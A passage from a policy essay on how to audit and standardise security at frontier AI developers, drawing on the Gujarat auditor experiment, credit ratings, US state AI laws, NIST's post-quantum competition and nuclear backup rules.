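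Ball's proposal deters developers from choosing lenient private bodies by punishing them collectively. If the commission revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a body known to be lax. But if most of the industry had joined the same body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might not dare to do it. Developers that expected this would be safest in the most popular body, however lenient it was, and by joining it they would all end up with the same assessor.

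### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control in India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

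The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which were chosen by lottery to use the new system. In that group, the regulator assigned auditors at random instead of letting the factories choose them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than factories usually paid. Engineers back-checked the auditors' work by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

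Under the old system, many auditors reported figures just below the legal limit. Their reports showed 7% of factories exceeding the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful where the regulator had assigned them, so differences in honesty or skill between auditors cannot explain the whole result.

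The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average factory from 50th to about 42nd in a ranking of 100, with the cleanest first. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the higher fee or the back-checks. The package also relied on two conditions that AI security may lack. First, anyone with the right instrument could repeat a smoke measurement, whereas two competent teams may disagree about whether a spy could reach the weights. Second, the factories had reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An honest report on a weak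 security plan would change little if no authority could demand a better plan.

### Payment cards and credit ratings

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard license security assessors but let the businesses being assessed choose and pay them. The assessors check compliance with the industry's security standard, usually once a year for large businesses. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed its assessment in April 2008, although intruders had entered its corporate network months earlier. They later stole the details of up to 130 million cards. The supermarket chain Hannaford was certified in February 2008, during a theft that affected about 4.2 million cards. Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began taking the details of 40 million cards from its shops.

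These cases don't prove that the assessors were lenient. Most large businesses that handle cards have a certificate, so many victims would have one even if every assessor were excellent. A business can also become insecure the day after an assessment. But the card industry's response made the certificates almost impossible to judge. In 2009 a Visa executive said that no company had yet been found to comply with the standard at the time of its breach. If investigators always conclude that the victim had fallen short, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. An AI law could avoid this by having someone other than the standard's authors investigate each theft and ask what the assessor should have noticed.

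Credit rating agencies offer better evidence about payment. They assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and since the 1970s borrowers have usually paid for the ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. In the early 1970s, when Moody's already charged borrowers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average. They rose to match Moody's after Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974. The timing suggests that who paid affected the ratings, although this was not a randomised experiment.

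The agencies' models also shared a mistake: they greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their highest rating to huge numbers of securities built from home loans. The official US inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given that rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Checking a second agency's rating gave an investor little protection, because both agencies relied on much the same assumption. Competition didn't produce the variety that Hadfield and Clark hope for, and may have discouraged it, since a borrower could take its business away from a stricter agency.

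In 2010 the US Senate voted for a system in which a public board would assign agencies to some of these securities. The final law ordered a study first, and regulators never introduced the system.

### Who selects the auditor under current law

Illinois, California and the White House have all adopted some form of outside assessment for AI developers, and all three let the developer hire the assessor.

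| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an assessment compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | SB 813 does not require one | No, it is a voluntary commitment |
| Who selects the assessor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | Apparently the company |
| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, at market rates | Apparently the company |
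| Who licenses the assessor? | Apparently nobody, but the auditor must have proven competence | A state agency designates assessors under SB 813, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors | Nobody specified |
| Who can dismiss the assessor? | Apparently the developer | The developer; the agency can also end a designation | Apparently the company |
| Is rotation or a second assessor required? | Apparently neither | Neither under SB 813 | Apparently neither |

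Illinois has the strongest law of the three. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor the material it needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days. The ban on financial interests should stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but it evidently does not cover the auditor's fee, which is the financial tie that the Gujarat experiment removed.

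Lawyers differ on how much the Illinois auditor must check. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, while Skadden describes one that covers all the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. On either reading, much of the audit compares a developer's conduct with a plan the developer wrote, so an honest auditor could find full compliance at a company whose model weights are easy to steal.

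California's SB 813 was originally closer to Ball's proposal. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, as the bill's source. An early version might have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no such protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

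SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations". These organizations may not accept a fee that depends on their findings, but an assessor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please its client. The agency can end a designation over conflicts of interest, false statements or lapses in the assessor's own cybersecurity. To help identify standards, it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This gives developers some influence over the rules for their assessors, though rivals may check each other's suggestions.

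Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 version would also have let the public report auditor misconduct, and the agency estimated that running the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025)). A register can help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, but the card industry's experience suggests that licensing is not enough if clients still choose their auditors.

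The White House Accord calls for an independent external auditor and an independent committee of the board. Managers would have less power over the auditor if that committee hired it. American law has required a similar arrangement for the financial audits of listed companies since 2002. The company would still pay for its own assessment, and the Accord gives no public authority the power to reject a lenient auditor.

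### Assigning assessors to a handful of developers

A legislature could copy the main features of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a fund, and an agency would assign each of them an assessor from an approved list at a fixed fee. A developer could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest, such as one that also worked for a competitor's security team, but could not dismiss an assessor for an unwelcome finding.

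Assignment would also solve the problem with limits on market share, which is that in Hadfield and Clark's market they would make assessors more dependent on each client. With central payment, limits would not have this effect, because no client could take its money elsewhere. If an agency assigned three assessors to five developers purely by chance, all five would have a 1 in 81 chance of getting the same one, so the agency should limit each assessor to two developers.

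Back-checks would be harder to design than they were in Gujarat. A second team could repeat part of each assessment without seeing the first team's results. The agency could also arrange with a few of the developer's staff to plant a harmless weakness, such as an old account with access to a dummy file, and see whether the assessor found it. This would measure thoroughness directly, without waiting for a real theft, but only for the kinds of weakness the agency had thought of.

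If each developer changed assessors every few years, the new assessor would catch some of the flaws the old one missed, though assessors with similar training will overlook some of the same ones. The European Union requires most listed companies to change their financial auditor after ten years, or up to twenty-four in some cases, but AI systems change too quickly for such long terms. Very frequent changes would create a security risk, because every departing assessor knows where its former client is weak. Terms of about three years might be a reasonable compromise.

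The number of competent assessors is the main practical limit. Assigning assessors at random achieves little if only one is approved. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Guaranteed fees from a central fund could encourage new firms to enter. Illinois has until its first audits fall due in January 2028 to decide whether developers should continue to choose their own auditors.

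## How can a standard keep variety and change in time?

Assessors will sometimes find that the standard itself is wrong. Developers then need an alternative without the same flaw, and the authority that sets the standard needs a quick way to change it. NIST prepared for the first need when it set out to replace the encryption that quantum computers may one day break.

### NIST's post-quantum competition

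A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which protect most internet traffic. In December 2016 NIST invited anyone to submit a replacement. It received 82 submissions by the deadline a year later and accepted 69 as complete. Each team had to publish its full design, summarise the known attacks on it and declare any patents. Cryptographers then spent several rounds trying to break the designs and posted their results on a public mailing list. NIST still encourages this. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked the list's members to attack the candidates in a later competition and look for errors in their security proofs.

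This arrangement makes capture harder, because the submitters don't choose the winners and every team has a reason to expose its rivals' faults. But NIST's own deliberations were not fully public. In 2022 Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer with a stake in several of the designs, sued NIST for records of the NSA's involvement.

Public attacks eliminated two prominent candidates that year. One was Rainbow, among the three finalist methods for signing documents. The title of Ward Beullens's paper, *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), gives the time and hardware needed to recover a secret key at Rainbow's lowest security level.

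SIKE, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key, failed more completely. One side's secret was a path between two elliptic curves, and even at the lowest security level there were about 10⁶⁵ possible paths. But the protocol also revealed where the path sent certain points. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to turn this information into a test of whether the first steps of a guessed path were right, which let them find the path piece by piece with a few hundred tests. The attack took about an hour on one processor core at the lowest security level and less than 21 hours at the highest. Jao (2022), one of SIKE's designers, accepted the result at once in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*.

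SIKE had survived almost five years of public scrutiny when it was broken, less than a month after NIST advanced it to a fourth round. Surviving attack doesn't prove that an algorithm is strong, so NIST also looks for algorithms based on different mathematics. Its main standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Status Report on the Fourth Round* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) explains that NIST wanted to reduce the risk that one mathematical breakthrough would leave "no viable standard". NIST therefore considered only candidates that did not depend on lattices, and chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes. It expects to finish the HQC standard in 2027 (NIST, 2025).

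To agree on a key at the lowest security level, two computers exchange about 6,700 bytes with HQC, the backup, compared with about 1,600 with ML-KEM, the main standard. NIST therefore still recommends ML-KEM for general use, so most users will share one algorithm until somebody breaks it. A spy who has recorded their traffic could then read it. Having a backup shortens the recovery from this kind of common-mode failure but can't prevent that initial loss.

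NIST's later competition, for additional signature methods, shows how AI is speeding up public attacks. In May 2026 NIST advanced nine candidates, including HAWK, which Anthropic's Mythos model weakened that summer. van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already shown that finding a certain hidden symmetry would halve HAWK's strength, measured in bits, and Mythos found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack cuts the work of breaking the smaller proposed version from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. Even the lower figure is more than any computer can do, and their working attack succeeded only against a practice version.

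HAWK's designers withdrew it anyway. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), whose company sells cryptographic inventories, the designers concluded that restoring the lost margin would make the scheme uncompetitive. The competition could absorb the loss because HAWK was the only one of the nine to use lattices (The Hacker News, *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme*, 2026).

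### Which features depend on keys

Cryptographers can publish a whole design because its only secret is the key, a number that each user generates and can replace. Anyone can therefore attack a copy on their own computer without permission. Designers can offer smaller versions as practice targets, and a claimed break is easy to check by testing the recovered key.

An AI developer's security programme has secrets throughout, including which contractor resets passwords, what sets off an alarm and who is on duty at night. Publishing them would help thieves. It is a crime for outsiders to attack a live data centre without permission, and an outsider who suspects that a guard would take a bribe has no harmless way to prove it. If a secret leaks, the developer can't replace its building or staff as easily as it could replace a key.

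Open competition would therefore suit only the parts of a programme that work like cryptography. One example is the software that releases weights after two employees approve. A developer could install it on an isolated machine with worthless weights and invite anyone to steal them. Even for these parts, NIST's pace would be too slow. Its first post-quantum standards came out almost eight years after the call for submissions. NIST chose the Falcon signature method in 2022, and its *PQC Standardization Process* page (2017, last updated June 2026) still listed the standard as in development.

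### How nuclear regulators require a diverse backup

Nuclear regulators have had to protect whole installations against shared faults. A digital system for shutting down a reactor often has four channels that measure conditions separately and vote on whether to shut it down. If all four run the same software, one programming error can disable them together.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy on software faults in reactor safety systems in 1993. A company that wants to install a software-based safety system must assume that a software fault disables every channel at once. For each accident in the plant's safety report, such as a burst cooling pipe, it must then calculate what the remaining equipment would do. If that equipment could not keep the consequences within set limits, the plant needs a different means of protection, with documented reasons why the same fault is unlikely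 to affect it. Operators must also have separate controls for starting the critical safety functions by hand.

A 1994 guide written for the commission lists six ways in which a backup can differ: the people who build it, the design approach, the software, the function it performs, the signals it measures and the equipment. Hiring different people is weak protection by itself, given how often Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes. Britain's Sizewell B plant goes further by pairing a computerised protection system with one that uses no software.

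Plant operators object to the cost of designing, licensing and maintaining a second system. A second system also brings problems of its own, including needless shutdowns. The industry argued that the policy discouraged plants from replacing ageing analogue equipment, which could leave them less safe. In 2023 the commission partly agreed. Companies must still analyse shared faults, but where a fault would do little harm, they can now use risk estimates to justify other measures or a simpler backup.

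An AI standard could follow the same order, requiring the analysis first and a purchase only if the analysis shows a need. Suppose a developer assumes that its login service has failed and finds that the approval system, the activity logs and the door locks all depend on it. The developer then knows where a second product would help most, and finding out has taken only staff time. The developer must add one step to the method and check whether someone who controls the first system could reach the second, because an intruder, unlike an accident, will deliberately target the backup.

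### Allowing different methods

An equivalence clause lets a company replace a listed control with another that works at least as well. The Federal Aviation Administration can certify an aircraft that does not literally comply with a rule if other features provide an equivalent level of safety, and it publishes these decisions. In AI security, a lenient official could use such a clause to approve a cheaper but weaker control, while a captured official could protect the seller of the listed product by demanding excessive proof from companies that propose alternatives. The best safeguard is to run the same break-in test on the listed control and the proposed alternative. The agency should also decide by a deadline, publish its reasons and let every developer use an approved alternative.

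A standard can also require a second independent layer from a different supplier. Most major web browsers now do something similar by combining ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an eavesdropper must break both. If an attacker has a 5% chance of defeating each of two independent layers and must defeat both to steal the model weights, the chance of theft is 0.25%. If the developer instead keeps one copy of the weights behind each product, the attacker needs to defeat only one product, and the chance rises to 9.75%. A badly worded clause that allowed this second arrangement could therefore make theft more likely than it would be with a single product.

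Products from different suppliers can still fail together if they share a component. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component for recording events, affected products from hundreds of suppliers. Developers would need to compare the components inside their two products and the services those products rely on. Security vendors would also have a reason to lobby for a clause requiring two products, since it obliges every developer to buy twice. An agency can limit that incentive by requiring a second product only where the developer's analysis shows that one failure would expose the model's weights.

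### Changing products and rules

A supplier that staggers updates sends new software to a few machines first and waits before sending it to the rest. In 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file after 78 minutes, but 8.5 million computers crashed. If the company had sent the file to 1% of those computers first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. For AI security, the first group should never include every frontier developer.

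Releasing updates in stages can leave the machines updated last more exposed than before, because an update often repairs a flaw that attackers can find by comparing the old and new versions. A standard could allow shorter stages for emergency repairs, but suppliers might label every update an emergency. They might also test risky updates on their smallest customers, who have the least power to complain. Requiring suppliers to report how often they use the emergency exception, and which customers receive updates first, would reveal both practices.

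Sunset dates help remove outdated rules by making each control expire after a fixed period unless the agency renews it and explains why. A two-year limit would have made NIST reconsider its password-lifetime rule at least a year sooner than it did. But opponents of a good control could then end it by delaying its renewal. The law should therefore let the named method expire while the duty to prevent the theft continues. Staggering the expiry dates would keep a small agency from having to renew every control at once.

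Some changes can't wait for a scheduled date. A law could require a review within, say, 30 days of certain incidents, and let the agency suspend a faulty control in the meantime. A credible demonstration of a flaw should trigger a review, as should actual harm, since NIST kept Dual EC for six years after researchers had shown how it could hide a back door. Companies will try to define incidents narrowly so that their own do not count. One alarming event may also lead officials to hastily adopt a rule that some vendor has ready.

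False alarms are a growing problem too. The Qtonic Quantum Research Team reports that after the attack on HAWK, members of NIST's mailing list worried that AI would produce more claims of weaknesses than experts could check. They suggested that such claims come with computer-verifiable proofs or working attacks on smaller targets. A review trigger for AI security could require similar evidence, such as a break-in on a test system, before the review period begins.

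### Finding flaws that companies share

Companies can learn from failures that almost happened. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses, removed the names and published the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. With a similar scheme for AI, developers that used other evaluators could have learned about Irregular's open connection, a mistake they might have made too.

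Removing names from a report protects a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it does much less for one of five developers, because mentioning an unusual chip may identify the company. Developers may therefore report little of value unless the law limits how officials can use the reports. If that legal protection is too generous, a negligent company could report a serious breach just to escape a fine. Competitors could also use meetings about near misses to agree on what they will resist. An independent body should collect the reports and write the warnings itself.

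An agency can also search for shared flaws by testing several companies for the same weakness. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would cope if an attack ruined the databases of their main systems, and made 28 of them carry out a real recovery exercise. An AI agency could test in one round whether someone can take model weights from a backup without a second approval, and in the next whether a stolen contractor account still works. If only one developer fails, it can fix its own systems, but if four out of five fail, the standard probably needs to change.

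The tests should take place in the same week, so that one developer cannot warn the others. The agency should also choose the questions itself, just as it should choose the attacker.

### How much can be public?

Outsiders can find errors in a standard only if they can read it. Publishing the drafts also helps them see who asked for a change, since the final rule alone reveals little about influence. But attackers can use some details directly. If a developer's alarm goes off when more than 5 gigabytes leave its network in an hour, a thief who knows the figure can send 4.9 gigabytes an hour and remove a 1,000-gigabyte model in about eight and a half days. The requirement to limit and monitor outgoing data can be public, but the alarm setting should be secret.

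| Material | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, and the type of attacker they must stop | Everyone | Outsiders can look for gaps |
| Drafts, company comments and meeting records, without trade secrets | Everyone | Outsiders can trace influence |
| Approved alternatives, in summary | Everyone | Competitors can use them and challenge weak ones |
| Test results for each developer | Everyone, after time for repairs | Customers can compare companies without thieves learning first who failed |
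| Repaired weaknesses | Everyone, after a fixed delay | Other companies can check for the same flaw |
| Test dates, exact scenarios and alarm settings | The agency and its testers | Developers could prepare for the test, and thieves could stay below the alarm |
| Unrepaired weaknesses and lists of suppliers | The developer and a few cleared officials | The combined list would show how to attack the whole industry |

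Publishing a weakness after a delay is normal practice in computer security. Anthropic disclosed the attack to HAWK's designers in June, according to Qtonic, and published it on 28 July. The delay needs a limit, or a company could keep an embarrassing flaw secret by never finishing the repair.

The main objection to this division is that thieves can learn what to expect even from general requirements. But hundreds of employees, auditors and suppliers must read a standard to follow it, so a foreign intelligence service will probably obtain a copy even if the standard is secret. A control that works only while thieves don't know about it therefore gives little protection.

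Even where some secrecy is justified, as it may be for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, officials may restrict too much, out of caution or to hide a concession. A law could require the agency to state publicly how many requirements it has restricted and in which areas. It could also let reviewers with security clearance and no ties to the developers read the restricted text and recommend publishing it. These reviewers would be few, so they would catch fewer errors than the thousands of people who can read an open standard.

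### When variety is not worth its price

Variety helps only if the alternatives are good. Rainbow and SIKE were both based on less familiar mathematics than the lattice methods NIST chose, and their failures show the risk of adopting a scheme mainly because it is different. NIST kept HQC but dropped Classic McEliece, another code-based candidate. Alagic and colleagues give limited demand as one reason, and note that each extra standard makes systems more complex.

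Even a small choice can cause mistakes. The ML-KEM standard allows two formats for storing a secret key. A participant in *Update of HQC*, a discussion on NIST's mailing list, complained that this had led to confusion and possible security vulnerabilities, and asked for a single format for HQC. Old options are also dangerous. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make some web connections use deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s, which servers still accepted for compatibility. Every alternative a standard permits needs a maintainer and a removal date.

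The other drawback of variety is that it spreads scarce experts across more products. Suppose 12 specialists can review security products, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a given flaw. If all 12 review one product, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will notice the flaw. If they split into groups of three to review four products, the chance for each product falls to about 66%. This calculation assumes that specialists miss flaws independently, which exaggerates the benefit of a larger group, but smaller groups will still miss more.

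As the five-developer example showed, uniformity is also better if it makes each company much safer and a single theft does most of the harm. It therefore makes little sense to require variety in routine settings, log formats and basic encryption software. Variety is easier to justify for login services, monitoring products and outside evaluators, where one failure could expose every developer and several competent suppliers exist or could develop. Where only one supplier is competent, developers should use it and prepare for its failure by keeping a tested way to disconnect the weights until the fault is repaired.
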